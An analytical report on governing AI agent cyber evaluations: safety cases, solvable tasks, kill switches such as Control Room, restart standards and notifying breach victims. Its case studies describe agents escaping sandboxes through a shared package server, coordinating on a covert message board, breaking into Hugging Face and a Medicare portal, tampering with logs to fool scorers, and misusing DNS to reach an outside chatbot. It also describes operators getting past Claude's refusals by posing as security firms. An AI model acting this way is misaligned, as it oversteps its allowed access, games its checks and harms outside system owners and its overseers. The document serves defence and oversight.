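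The check that a task is solvable matters because impossible tasks started the trouble at OpenAI. On 8 May an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files stored online, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. According to OpenAI, the agent searched for a solution for a long time and eventually tried to make the package server fetch outside material. The attempt failed but happened to leave a file on the server. The notes that became the message board began four days later.

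The July evaluation showed the same pattern on a larger scale. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one, though some of the unsolved tasks may only be hard.

The best way to prove that a task can be solved is to run a known solution in the same environment shortly before the evaluation, using only the tools and connections the agent will have. A solution that worked on the task author's laptop is weaker evidence, because the author may have had internet access. The targets must also stay up longer than the longest run, and the target in Anthropic's 24-hour environment did not.

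This check has a drawback. Tasks that no model has solved are the most useful for finding the upper limit of a new model's ability, but perhaps nobody knows whether they can be solved. Dropping all of them would make the evaluation safer but less informative. A developer could instead run them as a separate batch on a range with no outside connection and let the agent give up without penalty. The approver would then accept that some agents will look for a way out of the range, but would have good evidence that they won't find one.

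### How the number of runs changes the decision

A violation that is very unlikely in one run can be almost certain over a whole evaluation. If each run has a probability *p* of a violation and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one violation in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a rate of one violation per 1,000 runs, that chance is about 10% over 100 runs, 63% over 1,000 runs, and 99% over 5,000 runs, in which five violations are expected.

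The chance of a violation over 5,000 runs would fall to 1% only if the model's rate were about one violation in 500,000 runs. Confirming that rate by observation would take about 1.5 million runs without a violation. No developer is likely to do that for each new model, so good behavior in tests cannot justify a large evaluation with an open connection. The approver has to rely on evidence that a violation would stay inside the range.

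Real runs are not fully independent. Agents that share a server can copy each other, so violations may come in clusters. For the same average violation rate, clustering makes an evaluation with no violations more likely, but when violations do occur, they may involve hundreds of agents, as at Hugging Face.

### AISI's tests on the live internet

In its tests of July 2026, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. This is a hard case because no barrier failed. AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose, so even a perfect result on a sandbox test would not have helped the approver assess this risk.

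The decision to allow internet access had some justification. A public institute that advises on the threat from AI needs to know what an attacker could do with ordinary tools, and attackers have the internet. Browsing also needs no special permission from site owners, since anyone who puts up a public website expects visitors. An agent that only reads documentation and downloads tools is doing what those owners have accepted. Authorisation became a problem only when agents did more than that.

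An approver in July therefore had to estimate how often agents would go beyond ordinary use, and whether staff could step in before they did harm. Nobody had a reliable estimate, and the best way to get one was to approve the evaluation in stages. If AISI had started with 20 of its 122 runs, chosen at random, that batch would have had about an 85% chance of including at least one of the 10 offending runs. The approver could then have read the results before deciding whether to allow the other 102. This works only if reviewers can recognise a violation in a long transcript, and if the first batch includes every model, because some of the seven models behaved better than others.

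An approver using the safety case above would also have noticed that the prompt had no rules for using the internet, because a claim that the agent will stay in scope requires a scope that covers the internet. On balance, AISI's wish for realism was reasonable, but a single approval for all 122 runs would be hard to defend on that basis. AISI's findings are valuable, and a developer proposing the same arrangement today could no longer call the risk unknown.

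### Five cases

The verdicts in this table are analysis, not a summary of any organisation's rules. They assume a capable agent with its cyber safeguards off.

| Case | Whose authorisation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A sealed range | The tester's own | Approve in batches after the checks above |
| Someone else's software, run locally | Usually none beyond the tester's own, subject to the licence | Approve, with a plan for handling any flaws |
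| Live browsing | None for ordinary visits; each owner's for anything more | Refuse by default |
| The developer's own production systems | The team responsible for the system, and any affected outsiders | Test a copy first |
| An outside system with a published testing policy | The owner's, on the terms of the policy | Approve only if the terms clearly cover agents |

In a sealed range, the tester owns every target, so the only serious doubt is whether the range is really sealed. The incidents Anthropic reported in July show why the approver should ask for a same-day connection test. The approver can then approve thousands of runs at once, up to a stated maximum.

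When an agent attacks software run locally, such as a copy of a web browser on a machine the AI developer owns, no outside system is under attack. The browser's maker does not have to consent, although a commercial licence may restrict such testing. The danger is in what the agent finds, such as the two Chrome zero-days from OpenAI's V8 test. Before the run, the researcher should state who will be able to read new exploits, where they will be stored and how soon the maintainers will hear about them. The approver should also check whether the program contacts its maker for updates or licences, because that connection would give the agent a path to the maker's systems.

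There is little reason to refuse a run with live browsing if the safeguards can stay on. If they have to be off, the researcher should explain why using saved pages instead would spoil the measurement. The approver should then require a small first batch, a monitor that can block an action before it happens, and a person watching throughout. AISI's rate of one run in twelve is a poor guide to any particular model, but a researcher who expects a much lower rate should have to show why.

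A developer can authorise an attack on its own production systems, but the research team's manager may not be the right person to approve it, because the team that runs the service knows what might break. Customers' data may be on the same machines, and a cloud provider may own the hardware, so the developer's consent does not cover everything. Testing a staging copy avoids most of these problems, and AISI found real faults in its own platform that way. But copies differ from the live system, often in the settings that cause security flaws, so there can be good reason to test production afterwards. The approver should then check that there are recent backups, that outgoing traffic is blocked and that the operations team will be on duty.

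Many companies publish terms under which outside researchers may test their systems and report flaws. Such a policy authorises a run in advance, within the limits it sets. It may cover the company's website but exclude its payment provider, forbid automated scanning, or require researchers to stop when they come across personal data. The AI developer has to copy these terms into the run's scope and enforce them where it can. The run also still needs the developer's own approval.

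It is harder to tell whether the owner had AI agents in mind. A policy written for human researchers assumes a few people who work at human speed and can be held to their word. An owner who welcomes them may not have agreed to 5,000 agents at once, even if the policy does not forbid it. If the policy does not mention automated agents, the developer should write to the owner, describe the model and the number of runs, and wait for a clear yes.

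## Who can stop a run, and who can restart it

The safety case for a run includes a claim that staff would notice a violation in time. Noticing a violation helps only if someone has the authority to end the run and a reliable way to do so. Staff at OpenAI noticed agents misusing the research network on 27 June 2026, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, and let the run continue.

### Why to settle this before the run

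Stopping an agent requires a person or program that can see what it is doing, someone with the authority to end the run, and an off switch that works even if the agent already controls nearby machines. If any of these is missing, the run continues until it finishes or does damage that outsiders notice. An approver should refuse a run that lacks any of these, even if the sandbox looks good, because the off switch is there in case the sandbox fails.

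Speed is the main reason to decide beforehand who can stop a run. Mythos 5's malicious package reached fifteen systems within an hour. Responders can easily lose that hour finding out whose run it is and whether they are allowed to end it. A rule agreed in advance also protects them from pressure to let the run continue, because by the time an alarm goes off, the run has used expensive computing time and a colleague is waiting for the results.

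OpenAI's July evaluation went largely unwatched. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July, but the company didn't detect suspicious activity until 19 July. Hugging Face had announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI stopped the evaluation about nine days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

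Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An agent with those credentials might be able to disable the sensors or feed them false data. The monitor and the switch should therefore run on systems that the agent could not reach even if it took over everything around it.

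A practice range with no outside connection needs less supervision. A time limit and a simple software check may be enough overnight, as long as someone on duty can still shut the range down.

### Three decisions before the breach

OpenAI had three good opportunities to stop its cyber evaluations or keep them stopped. The table sets out what its staff knew each time.

| Date | What staff had found | What they did not know | Decision |
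|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents in a cyber evaluation were scanning the network and using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems | Agents had gained administrator access to the server the evening before | Let the run continue |
| 5 July | An unauthorised account, added software that could run commands, and changed settings on the server | The leaders of incident response did not know about the message board or what it meant | Take the server offline, cancel the agents' credentials and rebuild |
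| 7 July | The known flaws were blocked and new jobs no longer had the shared credential | The server had another flaw that agents could exploit | Resume cyber evaluations |

The agents' purpose helps explain the judgement of 27 June. Scanning a network and breaking into machines are normal in a cyber evaluation, so an alarm can look like a sign that the test is working. But the responders had already traced the activity to the package server, which was there to supply software and was not a target. Comparing the agents' actions with a written scope would have exposed the violation quickly. Anthropic now asks its evaluators to give their monitors the scope of the exercise, and to have the monitors end any run that violates it and alert a person.

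By 5 July, several teams at OpenAI had between them seen agents exchanging messages, agents on the internet and agents in control of a shared server. Although any one of these might pass for an odd result in a security test, together they meant that agents in supposedly separate runs were cooperating, had got out before and could take over the service that connected them. The leaders who needed all this information did not know about the message board, even though the responders of 27 June had described it.

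The restart on 7 July is the hardest of the three decisions to defend, because OpenAI already knew about an administrator-level compromise. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server had failed on 6 July, which was an encouraging sign. But agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the server came online.

OpenAI had closed the route the agents used to get out, but had not fixed what led them to look for it. The evaluation still contained tasks that no model had solved, and its runs still shared a server. The research model had also trained while the message board and the internet route were open, so it may have learned to look for them and kept doing so in the evaluation. A developer restarting after a compromise needs to know why the agents were trying to get out as well as how they did it.

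OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This is true but a little generous, since the responders correctly explained the 27 June alert in their first investigation. Better detection would have revealed the administrator access, but the responders also needed a rule that agents found using a system outside their scope must stop, whatever the explanation.

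### The rules for alerts since July

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes when staff should pause a model's activity. An automated monitor watches the model continuously and passes anything suspicious to more thorough AI reviewers. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of this system raising a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

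Under the August rule, the June run should have stopped because nobody could show that continuing was safe, but it continued because nobody saw a compelling reason to stop it.

The reversal matters because most alarms may be false even if the monitor is good. Suppose an evaluation has 10,000 runs, 10 of which contain a violation, and the monitor catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. It would raise about 100 false alarms and 9 or 10 real ones, so only about one alarm in 12 would be real. A responder who has dismissed eleven false alarms will be inclined to dismiss the twelfth, but the rule requires them to find a positive reason for doing so.

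Under these limits, an activity can still continue for an hour after the monitor flags a concern, with 30 minutes for the alert and 30 for the decision. The monitor may also flag the concern some time after the act. An hour is short enough to interrupt a long intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, but too long to stop an agent that is about to publish malicious software.

Anthropic's classifier works faster because it blocks an escape attempt and ends the task before alerting a person. It also reacts to aggressive probing of the test environment and to unexpected internet access. A false alarm interrupts one task, which staff can repeat. OpenAI's rule can pause a whole training run, so a mistake is much more expensive. Developers could combine the two approaches by letting software end a single run immediately and having people decide what happens to the rest of the evaluation.

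If a model loses reward in training whenever a classifier ends its task, it may learn to hide the behavior that triggers the classifier rather than to behave better. Anthropic says it modified the version of the classifier used in reinforcement learning to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

OpenAI's rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August the company extended it to every use of Astra with tools. Before July, its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not covered every research job that used tools.

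OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to generate the output being monitored, though this varies a good deal between jobs. That is enough that a team short of processors will be tempted to monitor only a sample. Smaller evaluators can catch the clearest violations with less computing, because simple software can detect traffic to an address that is not on the list. Anthropic accepts rule-based monitors like this as well as monitors that use a model.

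In the replay that OpenAI published in October, the new monitoring raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. A replay tests only detection, so it cannot show what the people who received the alert would have done. On 27 June, people received a correct alert and let the agents continue.

Agents may also find ways around the monitor. OpenAI found that its July agents sometimes tried to tamper with their logs to fool the automated scoring, though no attempt it observed changed the logs that its monitors receive. METR and Redwood Research later found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. A lack of alerts is therefore weaker evidence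 of good behavior than approvers might hope.

### The escape of 20 September

The first escape since OpenAI's security hardening tested the new rules. It happened in a training run for web searching, which had no offensive task. The agent was supposed to identify a person from clues, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found that a misconfigured DNS service let it question an outside chatbot. After a successful trial question, it sent 18 more, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four asked how to get wider access to the web.

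Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Both times are well within OpenAI's limits.

Staff expected the run to stop automatically. It did not, which caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped at all. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied, the decision took about five times as long as it should have.

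OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and an alert that disproves such an assumption should be enough to stop the run. OpenAI described the incident as "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, so the responders may not have treated the boundary as critical, but that would be a strange reading of the rule. Fortunately, the agent was only seeking help with a search, because two and a half hours is a long time to leave an agent running if it is trying to get better internet access.

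The failed automatic stop may have been worse than having none, because it gave people a reason to wait. In August OpenAI was working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answered a page. That software would not have helped in September, when somebody answered within minutes. Its timer should keep counting down until a responder either stops the run or records why the alarm is false. The software should also report whether the run has ended, so that nobody has to assume it has.

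The safety case may have had a gap here too. OpenAI's statement in Business Standard describes two assumptions: that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The second proved correct, but neither covers what should happen after detection, which is when OpenAI lost most of the time. An approver should therefore ask for a drill as well as a detection test. For the drill, staff can plant a harmless violation at an inconvenient hour and measure the time until the model stops producing output.

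### Control Room

OpenAI announced Control Room on 9 November, seven weeks after the escape. Every research job has to identify itself when it requests output from a model, so one order to the central service can cut a job off from all the models it uses. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, a researcher or a monitoring system can give the order.

Raj reports, from OpenAI's announcement, that model output ends at most 35 seconds after the order to stop. That limit does not include the time needed to detect a problem or decide what to do. The delay exists because the system briefly stores each permission instead of checking it for every request, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. In September, even an instant switch would have saved almost no time, because nearly all the delay came before anyone used a switch.

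Control Room can still speed up the decision, because a responder no longer has to find the right team or understand its code. The monitor can also trigger the stop automatically, which is the step that failed in September. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's November safety rules, describes such a stop when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

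If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests for model output. An attacker or agent that disabled the service would therefore stop the research rather than let the agents run uncontrolled. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this protection already covered frontier research at the time of the announcement and would extend to other research within days. However, one fault can halt everyone's work, which gives impatient researchers a motive to run models outside the system. OpenAI says it continually checks for such models.

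Ending model output does not stop what the agent has already started. CIOL points out that the research job itself may keep running without the model. The same problem can arise on a machine that the agent has broken into. In July, agents left a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Cutting off the model would have stopped it from sending new commands but left the program in place. A full stop therefore also requires closing the network connection, cancelling credentials and finding anything the agent left behind. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders had to disable 311 message repositories on the package server, along with administrator accounts that models had created.

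OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room, how often it has ended a job, or how many of those stops were false alarms. The design is convincing, but the 35-second figure is the company's own claim. Publishing a short record of drills would be more useful than making the switch faster.

### What evidence is enough to resume

After stopping the September run, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool-enabled use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of these models resumed on 1 October. This was the second such pause in three months. In the summer, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

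Critics object that developers say when they will pause but not what evidence they will need before resuming. Without a standard set in advance, a company can declare whatever it has done sufficient, and idle processors and competition give it strong reasons to do so. OpenAI's 2025 rule for Critical models had this weakness because it relied on a standard the company had not yet defined.

Developers can reply that they have attached conditions to particular pauses:

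| What stopped | Stated condition for resuming |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's research jobs that could run code or use tools to reach the internet | A separate check of whether each job could safely resume |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs to assess the model's behavior, test safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI's most capable models after 20 September | Confirmation that the gap is closed, and further attempts to break the defences |
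| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations | New practices for evaluators |
| Anthropic's remaining high-risk training environments | A manual review, or an improved classifier |

These conditions are better than nothing, and some are sensible. Trying a smaller run first produces evidence while less is at stake. Checking each job separately lets harmless jobs resume before the most dangerous one is cleared, and prevents a dangerous job from resuming just because the average job is safe.

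But most of the conditions describe work to complete rather than a result to achieve. A developer can meet the condition of "further attempts to break the defences" regardless of how many attempts succeed. Some did succeed in September, and OpenAI resumed after repairing the weaknesses the attacking agents had found. Finding and fixing them was valuable, but a test that finds several weaknesses also suggests that others may remain. It would be more reassuring if a second round of equally determined attempts, made after the repairs, found nothing serious.

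Before that second round, a developer can set a pass mark, such as 3,000 independent attempts that all fail, which would rule out a success rate above about one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. A pass mark set in advance is much harder to adjust afterwards than a general judgement that the defences have improved.

OpenAI used a more results-based test when it restored internal access to its long-horizon model earlier in 2026. It replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved, this time with a new monitor. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and that all the ones they missed were low in severity. The comparison is useful, but it covers only failures OpenAI had already seen, and OpenAI judged the severity itself.

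The same safeguards let the monitor pause a session and alert the user, who can continue the work after deciding that the alarm was false. That is reasonable for ordinary coding, where frequent interruptions would make the tool useless. It would be a poor rule for an offensive agent without safeguards, because the person who most wants the results could restart the run. In August OpenAI planned to define who may pause an activity after a misalignment incident and who may approve its restoration. Usually, different people should hold these two powers. Almost anyone on duty should be able to stop a run, since a mistaken stop delays the work, while a mistaken restart can harm outsiders.

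There is a good argument against requiring a complete restart standard in advance. Nobody can list the repairs for an undiscovered flaw. Before September, for example, few people would have thought to require a particular DNS setting. A rigid list could also delay a harmless run for weeks while staff tested something unrelated to the failure.

A standard could still be based on the assumptions behind the original approval. When an incident disproves an assumption, someone other than the person who made the repair should retest that assumption against a pass mark set beforehand. The pass mark should be higher than it was for the first approval, because that approval turned out to be wrong. In July, this would have meant testing whether separate runs could still communicate through the rebuilt server, as well as whether the known flaws were closed.

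OpenAI has moved some way towards this. On 28 September it published early guidelines for training safety cases that cover the investigation of misalignment incidents, and was still working on a framework to codify them. It restarted training three days later but decided not to continue training the model that had escaped, even though the training had correctly penalised the behavior. That is stricter than its decision in July, when it repaired the server and ran the evaluations again.

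Independent confirmation of fixes is still limited. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every weakness they had found that affected its production safeguards, but as of late October neither had verified the fixes. Outsiders could check a sample of fixes after a restart, and the developer would be bound to pause again if one failed. Outside approval of every restart could take weeks and is not needed.

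### A stopping plan for the sample run

The Larkfield Freight exercise needs only a short plan because it uses just three practice machines in a sandbox. The restart rules below are this report's own analysis, and they require more work after more serious events.

| Event | Immediate action | Who may restart, and when |
|---|---|---|
| A target goes down | Software ends the run | The researcher, once the target works |
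| The agent tries an address outside the scope and the firewall blocks it | Software ends the run and alerts the responder | The responder, after finding out why and checking other runs for the same attempt |
| The monitor raises an unclear alarm | Software pauses the run | The responder, after recording evidence that the alarm is false |
| The monitor or the stop service fails | Software blocks all model output | The responder, after a successful drill |
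| The agent reaches the internet or takes over a machine outside the scope | Software ends every run in the evaluation and closes the network | The approver, after a new safety case and an independent test of the repair |

The plan treats a blocked attempt as worth investigating, even though the firewall worked. One agent that tries a forbidden address may have made a mistake. If forty agents try the same address, the task may be impossible or the agents may be sharing information. The responder should then keep the whole evaluation stopped until someone knows which.

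## How these duties differ from defence against outside attackers' agents

A developer can approve, confine and stop a run because it controls the agent. When an attacker controls the agent, the developer can do much less, so it would be unreasonable to hold it to the same duties. The victim may not be able to tell the two cases apart. Hugging Face treated the July 2026 break-in as an attack and reported it to the police before anyone knew the agents were OpenAI's.

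### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, and confirms a handful of successful break-ins. The group built its own software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The software split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude.

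Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work in the spies' campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, from scanning a target to exploring its internal services, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the exploit. People also chose the targets, approved the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take. OpenAI's evaluation in July 2026 lacked such approval steps, and agents went from a practice task to another company's servers without anyone deciding that they should. The spies' approvals did not protect the victims, though, because the people giving them wanted the attack to succeed.

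Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got around the training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms testing defences, and each small task looked harmless on its own. Anthropic detected them only after sustained activity.

Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers. A ban has much the same effect as a stop order in OpenAI's Control Room, because both cut off the model's output. But Anthropic could not cancel credentials on the victims' systems, recover the stolen data or see anything the group did without Claude. It found evidence that the group had already handed its access to other teams. A banned group can also switch to another company's model, or to an open-weight model, which anyone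 can download and run without the maker's involvement.

Claude also hindered the group by accident. It sometimes invented results, such as credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its output. Defenders should not count on the much stronger models of 2026 making such errors. Misuse has continued, and a report that Anthropic published in September 2026 covers dozens of further groups, though not all necessarily ran cyberattacks.

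### What follows from being the operator

The table compares a developer whose model an outsider misuses, as in the GTG-1002 campaign, with a developer that runs the agent itself. The duties in the last column follow from the principle that someone who can foresee a harm and prevent it with reasonable effort should do so. This duty is stronger if their own activity creates the danger.

| | An outsider's agent | The developer's own agent | What the operator must therefore do |
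|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer trained the model, but an attacker is misusing it | The developer can correct the training or withdraw the model | Correct training that rewards breaking limits |
| Goals | The attacker sets them and may disguise them | The developer writes the task | Set a solvable task and a clear scope |
| Credentials and computing power | The attacker supplies or steals the credentials; the developer's servers run the model | The developer supplies both | Supply no more than the task needs |
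| Records | The developer sees only traffic with its model | The developer can record reasoning, commands and network activity | Monitor the records and search them for victims |
| Ability to stop | The developer can ban accounts | The developer can end the run and close its connections | Stop the run and remove what it left behind |
| Operator's intent | To do harm | Usually to measure or train a model | Admit what happened and cooperate |
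| Target's consent | None | The developer can ask beforehand | Get consent or keep the agent away |
| Third parties | The developer can warn those it identifies | The developer can prevent harm, trace those affected and help them | Warn owners promptly and help with repairs |

A developer that sells access to a model still has duties when an outsider misuses it. The developer should make the model hard to misuse, watch for abuse, cut off abusers and warn the victims it finds. If the attackers run someone else's model on their own machines, the developer can do none of this and is in the same position as any other company that might be attacked.

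The operator has to correct the training because nobody else can. When OpenAI reviewed the training of its research model, it found that agents had increasingly learned to probe their surroundings, especially when the expected tools failed, and that the scoring sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent, which had to recreate a software library without access to the original, found a way to reach it, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. Hugging Face could not have corrected this training, even with good defences.

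The developer also sets the agent's task, so it can check beforehand that the task has a solution and that the targets' owners have agreed. An attacker has no interest in either check. If the developer cannot ask an owner, it has to keep the agent away from that owner's systems.

In the July evaluation, OpenAI gave some agents the computing power to reason at much greater length than its products allow, to measure the models' full ability. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the message board. Long runs may be necessary for the measurement, but an operator knows which runs are long and can watch those most closely.

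An operator has a duty to search its records for break-ins by its own agents, because those records are far better than anyone else's and the victims may have no other way to find out. Hugging Face had to reconstruct the break-in from more than 17,000 recorded events, without knowing what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI could read the agents' reasoning, in which they wrote very openly about trying to deceive the automated scorer. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that in autumn 2026 OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents, using around 7,000 processors. An earlier stage of this search had uncovered a break-in at a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. At an Australian parliamentary inquiry, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that this break-in might never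 have come to light if the company had not reported it.

Similarly, Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own machines, but only OpenAI could end the runs that were controlling them.

Intent affects how much blame the operator deserves, but it doesn't reduce the damage or the victim's need to know. A developer that meant no harm also has a duty to warn the victim. Nobody expects a warning from spies, who depend on secrecy, but the developer has no comparable excuse for keeping quiet, and it can help with the repairs.

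### Is the agent a hostile insider?

In security, an *insider* is someone with legitimate access who may misuse it, such as an employee who copies customer records. Some events in 2026 suggest that a developer should treat its own agent as a hostile insider.

The strongest reason these duties differ is that a research agent starts inside the network with a valid login, whereas an outside attacker has to find a way in. OpenAI's agents needed only their shared download credential to build their first message board, so a defence designed only to detect intruders would have missed it.

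The agent's activity also resembles the work it is supposed to do, whereas an employee who steals records has to do something unusual for the job. This resemblance helps explain why responders let the run continue on 27 June.

The first of two main objections is that nobody meant any harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the break-in, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious as it worked out what it could do. A spy would have worried most about human reviewers, but OpenAI found little evidence that its agents had tried to mislead them, as opposed to the automated scorer.

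This objection doesn't justify weaker barriers. A firewall has to withstand what an agent can do, whatever its reasons, and the July agents took credentials and private data much as a thief would have. But the agents' motives matter for preventing the next incident. An agent that breaks out because its task is impossible will often stop if it has permission to give up, as Anthropic's replays showed, whereas that permission would not stop a spy. A developer that treated its agent only as an enemy might spend heavily on barriers and leave the impossible tasks in place.

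The second objection is that heavy controls slow down research, including research that helps defenders. They do, but weak controls are expensive too. By OpenAI's own figures, its search through old records cost more than $500,000 a day. Developers can also reserve the strictest controls for the most dangerous runs, provided they identify those runs correctly. An agent's safeguards and access are a better guide to the risk than the subject of its task. The agent in the Medicare case had an ordinary research task about medical spending, so a rule that covered only cyber evaluations would have missed it, even though it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards and could reach live government websites.

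Developers should therefore treat the agent as a hostile insider when they design barriers and monitoring, and as a badly instructed or badly trained system when they write tasks and investigate failures.

Most of the technical controls are the same for an outsider's agent and the developer's own. OpenAI names least privilege, separation between parts of a network and strong authentication as the fundamentals. It is also installing tripwires, decoys that raise an alarm when something touches them. All of these work against any intruder because they don't depend on who sent a malicious request. But a company defending itself from outsiders worries most about incoming traffic, while a company running an offensive agent must also protect everyone else from its outgoing traffic.

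Some duties belong only to the operator, because they require authority over the run. The operator has to choose the task, get the owners' consent, approve the run and set its scope. It must also end the run if something goes wrong, correct any training that contributed to the problem and search the records for victims. Kwon, speaking for the operator of an agent that had broken into an Australian organisation's website, suggested at the inquiry that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites from AI agents. That is good advice, because criminals will use such agents too, but better defences at the target do not remove any of the operator's duties.

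### When to tell the owners

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it found the connection, but waited at least 29 days to tell the Australian government.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11–13 July 2026 | 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia) |
| Owner discovered a break-in | In the week of 13 July | Only after OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI knew its agents were probably involved | 20 July | By 12 August |
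| OpenAI told the owner | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learned of the break-in | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 24 September, from the Australian government |
| The public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July, from OpenAI | 24 September, from the Australian government |

Hugging Face learned quickly who was responsible for the break-in, partly through luck. On 17 July OpenAI was still asking about it as a worried customer. Three days later, while investigating an alert on their own network, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials revoked and learned that it had already revoked two of them in response to the attack. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the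 name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

This exchange is good evidence that sharing incomplete information is useful. OpenAI got in touch before it knew what its agents had done. Each company had part of the evidence, and they worked out the cause within hours of comparing it.

OpenAI's public notice the next day was less impressive. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the headline that the two companies "partner to address" a security incident. Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected in The National (2026) that Hugging Face had found someone attacking it and then learned that the attacker was OpenAI. Her criticism is fair. The companies did cooperate, but Hugging Face was the victim and had detected the attack first.

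The Medicare case went much worse. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released to parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics institute. It then broke into the Medicare portal, where it read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company's security team had documented the incident by 12 August.

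On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address where the public can report security problems. Government staff first looked at the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email. The government was responsible for some of the delay, but OpenAI's choice of address made it more likely. The email also referred to a "security vulnerability", which a busy clerk could easily have taken for a routine tip. A notice of this kind should state in the first line that an agent broke in and when, and someone should telephone to confirm it arrived.

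Kwon apologised in person at the inquiry on 6 October. He said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that staff had seen the break-in as a technical matter to raise with their technical counterparts.

Waiting before notifying an organisation has some merit, because a first reading of a log can be wrong and a false alarm wastes the recipient's time. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, so even a modest error rate would worry several of them needlessly. OpenAI's Chris Lehane also told journalists in October that some recipients prefer a thorough analysis while others want to know at once.

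The owner of a system can act on very little information about a break-in. It can change passwords, take a server offline and save its logs before they expire, and it may know things that the developer cannot find out, such as what else the server holds. A developer investigating an outside attacker sometimes has a good reason to delay a warning, because a leak could lead the attacker to hide evidence or change methods. That reason doesn't apply when the agent is the developer's own, because the developer can stop it. On balance, the developer should tell the owner as soon as the records show that its agent probably got into the system, and it can correct the details later.

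OpenAI now accepts most of this, though its statements are inconsistent. Kwon told the inquiry that the company would notify people even before it fully understood an incident. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI took no more than 48 hours to tell the state of New South Wales about a more recent break-in. Nine days after the hearing, Lehane said that OpenAI contacts an affected organisation once it is "confident" that it has identified something. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, he did not commit to a deadline. Without one, a company can delay notification by continuing to investigate. The New South Wales case suggests that 48 hours is achievable, at least when real-time monitoring catches the incident. For incidents found in old records, the period could start when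 a reviewer identifies the owner.

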